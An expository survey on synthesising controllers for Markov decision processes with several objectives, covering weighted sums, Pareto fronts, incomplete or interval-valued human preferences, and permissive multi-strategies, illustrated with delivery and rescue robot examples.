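# Designing controllers for several objectives when human preferences are incomplete or uncertain

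## Controllers with several objectives and how weights settle their trade-offs

Controller synthesis automatically constructs a controller, for instance for a robot, a vehicle or a radio transmitter, from a mathematical model of the system and a specification of what the system should achieve. An algorithm computes a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far, and a proof that the policy meets the specification in the model. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe synthesis as the dual of verification. Verification checks whether a property holds under every policy, and synthesis checks whether it holds under at least one.

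Most specifications contain several objectives. A rescue robot should arrive quickly and keep away from fire, and a battery-powered sensor should report often and last for years. These objectives conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The usual method is to express that decision as a few numbers, called weights, and use an optimiser to find the controller.

### Models and policies

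The model is typically a Markov decision process (MDP), with a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and known probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Chen and Parker (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, model a rescue robot this way. Each road junction on a city map is a state, and each road leading out of it is an action. Because its sensors are noisy, the robot succeeds in driving down a road with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it was.

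A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history. A randomised policy may select actions at random at every step, or select a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it for the rest of the run. Many policies of interest are also memoryless, meaning that their choice of action depends only on the current state.

An objective is a quantity to minimise or maximise. The rescue model has two objectives, the number of road blocks travelled and the number of fire zones passed. Taking action a in state s adds a cost cᵢ(s, a) to objective i, and a policy's score on that objective is its expected total cost, the probability-weighted average over all possible runs. Chen and Parker keep this total finite by assuming that every policy reaches an end state with probability one. To maximise a quantity, such as the probability of success, a designer minimises its negative.

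With n objectives, each policy has n scores, which form a point in n-dimensional space. The achievable set is the set of these points for all policies. If policies may randomise, this set is convex, because a policy that follows π with probability p and π′ otherwise has p times the scores of π plus 1 − p times the scores of π′, so the whole line segment between any two achievable points is achievable too. For discounted costs, where later costs count for less, Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the set is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and that each corner belongs to a deterministic memoryless policy.

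Randomizing can help a controller meet several objectives at once. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or try for a train during a strike. The commuter wants a high chance of arriving within 40 time units and a short average trip. No deterministic policy both arrives on time with probability above 90% and keeps the average below 27 time units. Choosing randomly at the outset between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" achieves both. Main and Randour also prove that, as long as expected scores are finite under every policy, a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic policies can exactly reproduce any achievable combination of expected scores on n objectives.

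### Four routes for a delivery robot

A much smaller example shows how weights behave. A delivery robot can take any of four routes to its destination. Each route has an expected time in minutes and an expected risk in points on a fixed scale, and lower is better for both. The last column gives the weighted sum when time has weight w and risk has weight 1 − w.

| Route | Time | Risk | Weighted cost |
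|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 8 − 6w |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 + w |
| C | 9 | 1 | 1 + 8w |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 − 2w |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the points of all such policies form the Pareto front. None of the four routes, taken singly, dominates another, because in any pair the faster route is riskier.

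Weights settle the choice between A, B and C. In the last column, C has the lowest weighted total when w is below 3/7, B when w is between 3/7 and 4/7, and A when w is above 4/7. These thresholds come from exchange rates between time and risk. A weight of w on time makes a minute saved worth w/(1 − w) points of risk. Going from B to A saves three minutes and adds four points, so it lowers the total only if a minute is worth more than 4/3 of a point, which is the case when w exceeds 4/7.

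A weight is therefore meaningful only for particular units. If the designer recorded time in seconds and left w at 1/2, the robot would switch from B to A, even though nobody's opinion about speed and safety had changed.

### Solving for a fixed weight

With four routes, one can read the answer off a table. A city map has far too many policies to list, but the weighted sum makes listing them unnecessary. Because expectations add, the weighted sum of n expected costs equals the expected total of one combined cost, w₁c₁(s, a) + … + wₙcₙ(s, a), incurred at each step. The problem now has a single objective, so the standard algorithms for MDPs apply.

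Value iteration is the simplest of them. It keeps an estimate V(s) of the lowest combined cost still to come from each state, starts with zero everywhere, and repeats the update

V(s) ← minₐ [ Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

with V fixed at zero in the end states. Suppose the rescue robot has one road left to drive and each attempt costs 1 in combined terms. The estimates run 0, 1, 1.1, 1.11 and so on towards 10/9, since one attempt in ten fails and the robot has to pay again. Once the estimates have settled, the policy takes in each state the action that attains the minimum. With discounted costs there is a firm rate of convergence: as Grand-Clément shows, each round shrinks the largest error at least by the discount factor, and the size of the last change tells the designer when it is safe to stop.

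The alternative is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which everything is a sum of variables times constants. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use a variable y(s, a) for the expected number of times the controller takes action a in state s. The variables must be non-negative and must balance. For each state that is not an end state, the expected number of departures equals the expected number of arrivals, plus one if the run starts there:

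Σₐ y(s, a) = [s is the start] + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) y(s′, a′)

Subject to that, the program minimises the sum of y(s, a) times the combined cost of (s, a). The policy then takes action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in that state.

This form lets a designer add a hard limit on one objective as one more line. For instance, minimising the robot's time under a risk limit of 6 gives a fair coin toss between A and B, with an expected time of 3.5 minutes.

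A policy that minimises a weighted sum with all weights positive is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a strictly smaller weighted sum. This can fail if a weight is zero. With all the weight on time, for example, a detour costing (2, 9) would tie with route A, and the algorithm might return the detour. Conversely, a theorem in Grand-Clément's notes shows that for polytopes, every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the weighted sum for some choice of positive weights. Weights therefore reach the entire front, though in a slightly weaker sense than this suggests.

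### What a sweep over weights misses

No weight gives D the lowest weighted cost. Route B beats it for w up to 4/7, and route A beats it for larger w. No single route dominates D, but a fair coin toss between A and B does, because its expected costs of (3.5, 6) match D on risk and save half a minute. The achievable set is a triangle with corners A, B and C. The front consists of the two lower sides, from A to B and from B to C, while D lies on the third side, between A and C.

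Forejt and colleagues give an algorithm that traces such a front by choosing its weights adaptively. On the four routes, it would first put all the weight on time, which yields A, and then all the weight on risk, which yields C. It would next try w = 1/2, where A and C tie, and find B. The last two weights would be 4/7, where A and B tie, and 3/7, where B and C tie. Neither yields a point with a lower weighted sum, so the optimiser would have found the whole front in five runs without returning D.

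Whether that is a loss depends on whether the robot may choose its route at random. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons to forbid this. Random behaviour is hard to reproduce and so hard to debug, medical users dislike it, and a manufacturer wants every copy of a product to have the same design. Suppose a customer requires an expected time of at most 4 and a risk of at most 6. Without randomisation, only route D qualifies, and a designer who searched only by varying the weights would conclude that no route did.

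The ban on randomising also makes the problem harder to compute. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy meets given bounds is NP-complete even for two objectives, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If policies may randomise, the same question takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. Their benchmark models often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic memoryless policies, but they could still use integer programming to approximate the Pareto front for models with tens of thousands of states.

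Even with coin tosses allowed, weights cannot single out every point of the front. At w = 4/7, route A, route B and all mixtures of the two have the same weighted cost, and at any other w, either A or B has a lower weighted cost than the mixtures. A designer who wants the point (3.5, 6) therefore can't select it with a weight, but can with a risk limit. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, make the same criticism of weight sweeps in general and add that some trade-offs are nonlinear. For example, hardware wear increases more than proportionally with transmission frequency. A nonlinear score can't be split into a cost per step, so standard value iteration fails. But if the score always improves when one cost falls and the others stay the same, Luo and Pappas show that its optimum still lies on the front, as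 a mixture of at most n deterministic policies.

### Temporal goals

Some demands are awkward to express as costs that add up step by step. For example, "deliver the parcel, and stay out of the loading bay until the gate light is green" concerns the order of events over a whole run. Temporal logic is a formal language for such conditions, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most common variety in this field. Most of what follows needs only two of its operators. "Eventually p" is true of a run if p holds at some moment. "p until q" is true if q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before that. The robot's errand is then "eventually delivered" together with "outside the bay until the light is green". A run in which the light never turns green fails the second condition.

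Operators can also be nested. Etessami and colleagues consider a server with two clients, where the goal for each client is that every request eventually receives a response.

A run either satisfies a temporal goal or doesn't, so the natural objective is the probability of satisfying it. The algorithm translates the goal's formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks how much of the goal the run has completed. It then pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. In the paired model, the controller has to reach a certain set of states. If it receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches them, and no other reward, its expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying the goal. The weights then apply to this total as before.

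Etessami and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single choice among three actions and two goals. The first achieves goal one with probability 0.6 and never achieves goal two. The second achieves goal two with probability 0.8 and never achieves goal one. The third achieves each goal with probability 0.5, which gives it the highest weighted sum when the weights are equal. In larger models the policy may need memory as well as random choices, because the right move in a corridor can depend on whether the robot has already been to the gate.

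### What the proof covers

The resulting policy is guaranteed to have the lowest possible weighted expected cost, but only under this model and these weights. The guarantee concerns averages, so a single delivery on route B can still go badly.

A toy model of Grand-Clément's shows how a small error in an estimated probability can lead to the wrong policy. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and the other action has the two probabilities reversed. The first action is better only when p is above 1/2. An engineer who estimates p at 0.55 when its true value is 0.45 gets a policy that picks the worse action every time, even though it is provably optimal for the estimated model.

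The preference is the same kind of input. Raising the weight on time from 0.55 to 0.6 switches the delivery robot from route B to route A, which has twice the risk. The computation provides no way to tell if 0.6 is the wrong weight. It might be wrong in three ways.

The person may have a definite trade-off in mind that the designer knows only roughly. Chen and Parker point out that people find it hard to state weights, and that different ways of asking, such as ratings or pairwise comparisons, can produce different weights for the same person. They therefore use an interval for each weight.

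Sometimes a controller has to be built before anyone has stated a preference. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) treat this as the normal case for learned controllers, because users want speed in an emergency and low energy use on an ordinary day. Training therefore has to prepare policies for many weights in advance.

Finally, for some pairs of outcomes there may be no preference to find. Someone who has thought carefully about routes A and C may prefer neither and also deny that they are equally good. Every weight vector either ranks one route above the other or scores them as equal, so any choice of weights imposes a judgement that this person does not hold.

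## Incomparable, indifferent and unknown: what an incomplete preference is

A customer who looks at the delivery robot's routes A and C and picks neither may find them equally good, may not yet have worked out which is better, or may have thought it through and found no ranking. The designer needs to know which, because tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose between equally good routes, but asking a question is better when the customer hasn't yet worked out a preference.

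### Four ways to compare two options

A preference relation, written ≿, holds between options x and y when x is at least as good as y. Every option is at least as good as itself, and the relation is transitive, so x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z. There are four possibilities for any pair.

| x ≿ y | y ≿ x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x is better (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | y is better (y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | indifference (x ~ y) |
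| no | no | x and y are incomparable |

A preference relation is complete if the case in the last row never occurs. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) uses partial orders, which allow incomparable options but rule out indifference between distinct ones.

The small-improvement test uses transitivity to tell the last two rows apart. Suppose x and y are equally good, and x⁺ is a slightly better version of x. Then x⁺ ≿ x and x ≿ y, so x⁺ ≿ y. If y ≿ x⁺ were also true, then x ≿ y would imply x ≿ x⁺, which contradicts the assumption that x⁺ is better than x. So x⁺ must be better than y. A customer who is indifferent between routes A and C should therefore choose A as soon as its risk drops from 8 to 7.9. If the customer prefers the safer A to the original but still can't rank it against C, then the original A and C were not equally good to them.

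Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such a pair a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A slightly higher salary abroad would persuade someone who was indifferent to emigrate, but someone who finds the options hard to compare could be no closer to a decision.

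The improvement in the test has to be one that the customer recognises. If they can't perceive a tenth of a point of risk, their failure to respond to it proves little. More importantly, a customer who has a definite trade-off but has not yet worked it out would give the same answers as one whose options are incomparable. The test can therefore distinguish incomparability from indifference, but not from a preference the customer doesn't yet know.

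Incomparability is harder to identify when an observer sees only choices. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, points out that a person who picks x over y either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. If preference just means choice, a person who takes the bribe was close to indifferent and a person who refuses it had a strict preference, so neither response would indicate incomparability. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, that people stay with what they have or had planned unless they prefer the alternative. A customer who cannot compare A and C would then refuse C plus a small bribe if already using A, and refuse A plus a small bribe if already using C. An indifferent customer would take the bribe in both cases. However, people who dislike giving up what they have would also refuse both times, so this pattern does not prove incomparability.

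### The axioms behind a single utility function

The case for representing a preference by one number per outcome rests on a theorem about lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, so every policy in an MDP produces one. For lotteries p and r and a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r means playing p with probability λ and r otherwise. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

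1. **Completeness.** For any lotteries p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p.
2. **Transitivity.** If p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
3. **Independence.** If p ≿ q, then λp + (1 − λ)r ≿ λq + (1 − λ)r for every r. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides changes nothing.
4. **Continuity.** A small enough change in probabilities does not overturn a strict preference. This excludes, for example, someone who would accept no increase in risk, however small, for any saving of time.

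In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern started from a slightly different list and derived a utility function u such that p ≿ q exactly when the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so au + b represents the same preference whenever a is positive.

Their method of measuring utility depends on completeness. To compare the utility of one unit of some good with that of two, they offer a person either one unit for certain or a gamble that gives two units with probability a and otherwise nothing. Someone who takes the certain unit values it at more than a times the utility of two units, and someone who gambles values it at less. If the person "cannot state a preference either way", they take the utility of one unit to be exactly a times that of two. But an undecided person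 might be unable to state a preference whenever a is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the ratio of the two utilities can't equal all of those values.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. They regarded whether preferences are complete as a question of fact. They wrote that a mathematical theory was still possible without completeness and would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought such a theory more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it.

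### Objections to completeness

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Real people violate all of them to some extent, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some decisions concern hypothetical situations that a person will never face, others are too complex for intuition, and sometimes a person can make only rough statements about their preferences. In Aumann's example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the chances are reversed, and does not want to name the break-even point. Aumann asked whether rationality requires such a person to fix one. A robot's customer may likewise be sure that saving ten minutes justifies one point of risk and that saving one minute does not justify ten points, but have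 no exact exchange rate between time and risk.

Bewley objects to requiring complete preferences when probabilities are unknown. When people know the probabilities and face similar lotteries many times, expected values come close to what they get, so ignoring the expected utility axioms would be foolish. Bewley sees no comparable argument for completeness when the probabilities are unknown. On his view, rational people use reason and the available information to serve their interests and values as well as they can. If those interests and values do not rank two options, choosing either one violates no ranking. Critics reply that haphazard choices between incomparable options can lead a person through a cycle of losing trades, and Bewley responds with his inertia assumption.

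Bewley's formal model keeps one utility function and replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them. One gamble is better than another if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose a shortcut saves the robot ten minutes if a gate is open and adds ten if it is shut, and the engineer can only place the chance of an open gate between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected saving then lies between −2 and 4 minutes, so neither route is better, and by inertia the robot stays on its planned route. If a survey raises the lower bound to 0.55, the expected saving is at least one minute under every distribution, and the robot should take the shortcut.

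This customer knows exactly what a minute is worth and is undecided only about the gate. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes this indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes, where a person is sure of the probabilities but not of the values. Trade-offs between speed and safety mainly involve indecisiveness in tastes, though a controller can face both problems at once.

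A preference can also be incomplete because it belongs to a group. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) covers a decision maker made up of several people with different objectives. Suppose a hospital robot serves patients and staff, and a change counts as better only when it benefits at least one group and harms neither. The resulting preference is incomplete even if every person has a complete one.

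*Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports experimental evidence for incomplete preferences that arise because people hold several probabilities for an ambiguous event. This evidence supports Bewley's kind of incompleteness more directly than it supports the speed-and-safety kind.

### Several functions in place of one

Suppose the robot carries one parcel of medicine for a clinic and one for a school. In outcome a both parcels arrive, in b only the clinic's arrives, in c only the school's arrives, and in d neither arrives. The customer ranks a best and d worst, and finds b and c incomparable.

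No single function represents this preference, because any function, like any weight vector, would have to rank b and c or score them as equal. Two functions suffice, however, one for the clinic and one for the school:

| Outcome | Clinic | School |
|---|---|---|
| a: both arrive | 1 | 1 |
| b: clinic only | 1 | 0 |
| c: school only | 0 | 1 |
| d: neither arrives | 0 | 0 |

One outcome is at least as good as another exactly when both functions agree that it is. They agree about every pair except b and c. This is a multi-utility representation, a set U of functions such that

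x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Ok (2002) proved in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* that a preference over outcomes has a continuous representation by a vector of utilities if it is, in a certain sense, not too incomplete. Evren and Ok (2011) found in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that the requirements for representing a preference by a set of utility functions are surprisingly weak unless the set has to be finite.

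As Candeal notes, every partial order on finitely many outcomes has a finite representation. The number of functions needed can still grow with the number of outcomes. One of Candeal's examples has three lower and three upper outcomes, with no ranking inside either group. Each upper outcome beats two of the lower ones and is incomparable with the third, its partner. This order needs three functions. For each pair of partners, some function must put the lower outcome above the upper one, or the functions would unanimously rank the pair. But no function can do this for two pairs at once. If u(l₁) > u(h₁) and u(l₂) > u(h₂) for lower outcomes l₁ and l₂ with partners h₁ and h₂, then u(l₁) > u(h₁) ≥ u(l₂) > u(h₂) ≥ u(l₁), which is impossible. With infinitely many such pairs, no finite set of functions is enough.

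### From outcomes to lotteries

A controller chooses between lotteries, and the ranking of the four parcel outcomes is not enough to compare them. A fair coin toss between a and d and a fair coin toss between b and c both have expected scores of 0.5 for the clinic and 0.5 for the school, so the functions in the table rate them equally. A customer who wants at least one building to receive medicine would prefer the toss between b and c. Changing the scores of b to (0.9, 0.3) and those of c to (0.3, 0.9) represents this preference, because it raises the expected scores of that toss to (0.6, 0.6). The ranking of the four outcomes stays the same.

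Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok therefore begin with a preference over lotteries. They drop completeness, keep transitivity and independence, and use a slightly stronger form of continuity: if pₙ ≿ qₙ all along two convergent sequences of lotteries, the same holds for their limits. If the set of outcomes is compact, as every finite set is, Dubra and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies these conditions exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of continuous functions such that

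p ≿ q if and only if Eₚ[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where Eₚ[u] is the expected value of u under p.

The finite case has a geometric explanation. Because of independence, whether p ≿ q depends only on the difference between the two lists of probabilities. The differences that count as improvements form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another improvement. Continuity means that the cone includes its boundary. Every such cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space consists of the changes that do not lower the expected value of one utility function. If the preference is complete, the cone is itself a half-space (except in the trivial case of indifference between everything), and one function is enough. An incomplete preference has a narrower cone, which requires several half-spaces and therefore several functions.

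The same geometry is useful for computation. Aryal (2025) explains in *Coordinate-free utility theory* that, for a finite set of alternatives, each favourable comparison puts one linear inequality on the admissible utility functions. A designer can therefore use linear programming to check whether a further comparison follows from those already collected.

Leonetti (2025) shows that an analogous characterisation, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, fails when the set of outcomes is uncountable. This answers a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open.

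One can also keep a single function and require less of it. Aumann looked for a function u that gives x a higher expected value than y whenever x is strictly better, and the same value whenever they are equally good. The converse need not hold, so x can have a higher expected value without being better than y. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (Aumann, 1964) withdrew one of the original paper's theorems as stated and showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra and colleagues construct such a function under their own axioms by adding up suitably scaled members of U.

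An option that maximises an Aumann utility is always nondominated, meaning that no available option is strictly preferred to it. But nobody can reconstruct the preference from the utility. Adding the two columns for the parcels gives scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which looks like indifference between b and c. Counting the clinic double gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which looks like a preference for b over c.

### Three reasons to end up with a set

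Suppose a designer has established that the weight w on time lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Route C has the lower weighted cost at 0.4 (4.2, against 5.6 for route A), and A has the lower at 0.6 (4.4, against 5.8 for C). The set of utility functions therefore leaves A and C unranked, but the designer cannot tell from the set alone why it contains more than one function.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) distinguish intrinsically indecisive people from people whose complete preferences an observer has only partly identified. Splitting the second group again gives three ways a weight can be wrong. An uncertain preference is one the designer knows only roughly, a partly specified preference is one nobody has yet fully stated, and an incomplete preference has no single true weight behind it. All three can produce the same interval from 0.4 to 0.6, but they differ in what further questions can achieve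 and in whether an average over the interval means anything.

When a preference is uncertain, further questions can in principle shrink the set of possible weights to a point, because the customer has a true weight. Routes A and C tie at w = 0.5, so a customer whose true weight is 0.47 picks C, and that choice rules out the upper half of the interval. Ten well-chosen questions, answered correctly, would reduce the interval's width from 0.2 to about 0.0002. Mistaken answers slow this down.

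A single statement may be enough to complete a partly specified preference, but it has to come from the right person at the right time. The customer may want a weight of 0.6 when the parcel is urgent and 0.4 on an ordinary day. The designer can't find out which day it will be by asking more questions at the factory, and so should prepare a policy for each weight and let the customer choose before departure.

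When a customer's preference is incomplete, the designer can ask questions to rule out the weights that the customer definitely rejects, but after that, more questions don't narrow the weights further. The customer truthfully picks neither A nor C, however often the designer asks. Forcing an answer does not help, because the customer may choose at random and reverse the choice next time, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) note in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*.

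In practice these cases are hard to tell apart. A customer who keeps answering "neither" after time to think and a few small improvements to an option is probably not just uninformed, but no fixed number of questions can prove this. A definite answer also doesn't prove that the customer already had the preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a long interview may help a customer form a trade-off they did not have at the start.

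There is a good argument for averaging over the set when the preference is uncertain, but the result depends on how the weights are scaled. If w is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the expected weighted cost of each route is its cost at w = 0.5, where A and C tie at 5. This tie depends on the convention that the weights on time and risk sum to one. If the designer instead fixes the value of a point of risk at 1, a minute is worth either 2/3 or 3/2 of a point, which averages to 13/12. Route A then wins, because it saves seven minutes compared with C and adds seven points of risk. If the designer fixes the value of a minute at 1, a point of risk is worth 13/12 minutes on average, and C wins.

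Averaging over the same two hypotheses, with the same probabilities, has now produced a tie, a win for A and a win for C, so averaging needs a common unit as well as probabilities. Sometimes the situation provides one. If an insurer charges a known price per point of risk, and the only doubt is what the customer would pay to save a minute, it makes sense to hold the value of risk fixed.

When a preference is only partly specified, averaging is wasteful if the customer will specify the rest before the robot has to leave. A controller built for w = 0.5 takes route B, which is not the best of the four routes at either w = 0.4 or w = 0.6. If the robot has to leave before it hears from the customer, B is a sensible compromise, since it costs only 0.2 more than the best route at either weight. Averaging across different users has the further problem that it requires comparing one person's utility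 with another's, and Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their theory provides no basis for such comparisons.

An average of the functions that represent an incomplete preference has no true value to estimate, because it depends on how each function is scaled. Under the uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues, two sets of functions represent the same preference over lotteries exactly when they generate the same closed cone, once constants are added. A designer can therefore multiply any one function in the set by any positive number without changing the preference. The plain average of the two parcel functions gives b and c 0.5 each. Multiplying the clinic's function by ten leaves the customer's preference unchanged but raises b's average to 5, while c's stays at 0.5.

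A designer may still use an average of the functions to choose an option. If there are finitely many functions and each has a positive weight, the average is an Aumann utility, so it never selects an option when a strictly better one is available. But the resulting choice between b and c is the designer's, and the customer's preference does not support it over the alternative. Averages can also miss acceptable options, as weighted sums of time and risk miss route D when the robot may not randomise.

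## Weights known only within intervals

The weighted-sum method needs a single number for each weight, so a designer who knows only that the weight on time lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can't use it directly. The designer could use the midpoint, but the result wouldn't reflect the uncertainty. Chen and Parker keep the whole interval and compute a set of acceptable policies. The robot or its operator then chooses among them during the run.

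### From weight intervals to cost limits

An interval weight vector gives each objective i a lowest weight lᵢ and a highest weight uᵢ. A weight vector w is admissible if its entries sum to one and lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i. The intervals can cover one person's differing answers or the answers of several people.

In the rescue example, the weight on distance lies in [0.2, 0.7] and the weight on risk in [0.5, 0.9]. The two weights must sum to one, which narrows both intervals. Risk has a weight of at least 0.5, so distance can have at most 0.5. Distance has a weight of at least 0.2, so risk can have at most 0.8. The admissible (distance, risk) weights form a line segment from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5).

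In general the admissible weights form a polytope, and its corners are the extreme weights. For each extreme weight, the algorithm uses value iteration to find a policy with the lowest weighted cost, and records what that policy is expected to cost on each objective. The rescue robot has a different best route at each end of the segment:

| Weights (distance, risk) | Best route | Expected distance | Expected risk |
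|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | short route | 6.66 | 1.12 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | safe route | 8.89 | 0 |

These figures correspond roughly to six blocks with one fire zone and eight blocks with none, since each move takes 1/0.9 attempts on average. The smallest and largest recorded costs on objective i become its limits, bᵢ and Bᵢ. These are [6.66, 8.89] for distance and [0, 1.12] for risk. The limits form a box in the space of costs, and the controller's costs must stay inside it. The number of extreme weights can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, so this step takes much more computation when there are many.

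### Menus of actions

A multi-strategy assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. A policy complies with the multi-strategy if it always chooses an allowed action. Ten junctions with two allowed roads each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 compliant policies, and there is no need to list them. If fire closes one road, the robot can take the other allowed road without computing a new plan.

Chen and Parker take this idea from *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), which applies it to a single objective. In one of its examples, a robot must reach its goal in at most five moves on average. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so a multi-strategy can allow both first moves. The best multi-strategy forbids only one action, a move north at a later junction. If the limit is raised to 16 moves, it doesn't need to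 forbid any.

The menus must be safe in every combination, so it is not enough for each action to be optimal on its own. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) gives an example with two states from which a controller must reach a target. In each state, one action leads to the target and the other leads to the other state. Each action is optimal on its own, because the target remains within reach. But a controller that allows all four may move between the two states forever. Forbidding either of the moves between the states prevents this, so there is no unique largest multi-strategy. Chen and Parker's assumption about end states rules out such loops.

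A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that complies with it has an expected cost between bᵢ and Bᵢ on each objective i. The goal is to find a sound multi-strategy that is optimally permissive, meaning that it forbids the fewest actions in the states the robot can still reach.

Permissiveness can be measured in ways other than counting actions. Dräger and colleagues let the designer set a separate penalty for forbidding each action. They also consider the expected total penalty during a run, to which forbidding an action in a rarely visited state adds little. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields, which are monitors that block another controller's unsafe actions. It calls a shield saturated if no further policy could be allowed without losing safety. In one of its examples, the shield can allow a risky action in either of two states but not both, so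 there are again several ways to be as permissive as possible.

Random menus can be more permissive than fixed ones. Suppose action a earns a reward of 1, action b earns 0, the expected reward must be at least 0.5, and forbidding b carries a penalty of 1. A fixed menu must forbid b to meet the requirement. A controller that offers only a with probability 0.5 and only b otherwise also meets it, with an expected penalty of 0.5. Chen and Parker use only fixed menus.

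### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, the variable η(s, a) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s and 0 if it forbids it. For each objective i and state s, μᵢ(s) stands for the lowest expected cost still to come under any compliant policy and νᵢ(s) for the highest. M is a large constant. The program minimises

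M · Σₛ,ₐ (1 − η(s, a)) + Σᵢ (νᵢ(s₀) − μᵢ(s₀)),

where s₀ is the start. The first sum counts the forbidden actions. The second only breaks ties, in favour of multi-strategies whose costs vary less. For the count to take priority, M has to exceed the combined width of the cost intervals.

One pair of constraints concerns which states the robot can reach. Let In(s) be the number of allowed actions in other states that might lead to s, with In(s₀) set to 1. Then for every state s,

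Σₐ η(s, a) ≤ M · In(s) and M · Σₐ η(s, a) ≥ In(s).

If no allowed action leads to s, the left-hand constraint disables every action in s. If some allowed action leads to s, the right-hand constraint requires at least one action to be allowed in s, so the robot always has an action to take.

The next pair tracks costs. For every objective, state and action,

μᵢ(s) ≤ cᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) μᵢ(s′) + M · (1 − η(s, a))

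νᵢ(s) ≥ cᵢ(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) νᵢ(s′) − M · (1 − η(s, a))

When a is on the menu, the last term vanishes, so the lowest cost from s can't exceed the cost of taking a and continuing at the lowest cost, and the highest cost from s can't fall below the cost of taking a and continuing at the highest cost. When a is off the menu, M makes both inequalities true whatever the other values are. For the rescue robot's distance and the road west from the start to the next junction s₁, the first inequality is μ(s₀) ≤ 1 + 0.9μ(s₁) + 0.1μ(s₀) + M · (1 − η(s₀, west)).

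The last group of constraints, μᵢ(s₀) ≥ bᵢ and νᵢ(s₀) ≤ Bᵢ for every i, keeps the costs inside the box. With two objectives, the lower limits make no difference. Any plan shorter than the short route must be riskier, or it would dominate the short route, so it already breaks the upper limit on risk. With three or more objectives, the lower limits can exclude policies that suit weights outside the intervals.

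For the rescue map, the program has 15 yes-or-no variables, 44 real-valued variables and 90 constraints, and a standard solver finishes in less than a second. The resulting multi-strategy has exactly two compliant policies, the short route and the safe route.

Such programs can be much harder. Dräger and colleagues prove that permissive synthesis is NP-hard by reducing the knapsack problem to it, so that choosing which items to pack becomes choosing which actions to allow. In practice the solver finds a series of increasingly permissive multi-strategies. All of them are sound, so a designer who runs out of time can use the latest.

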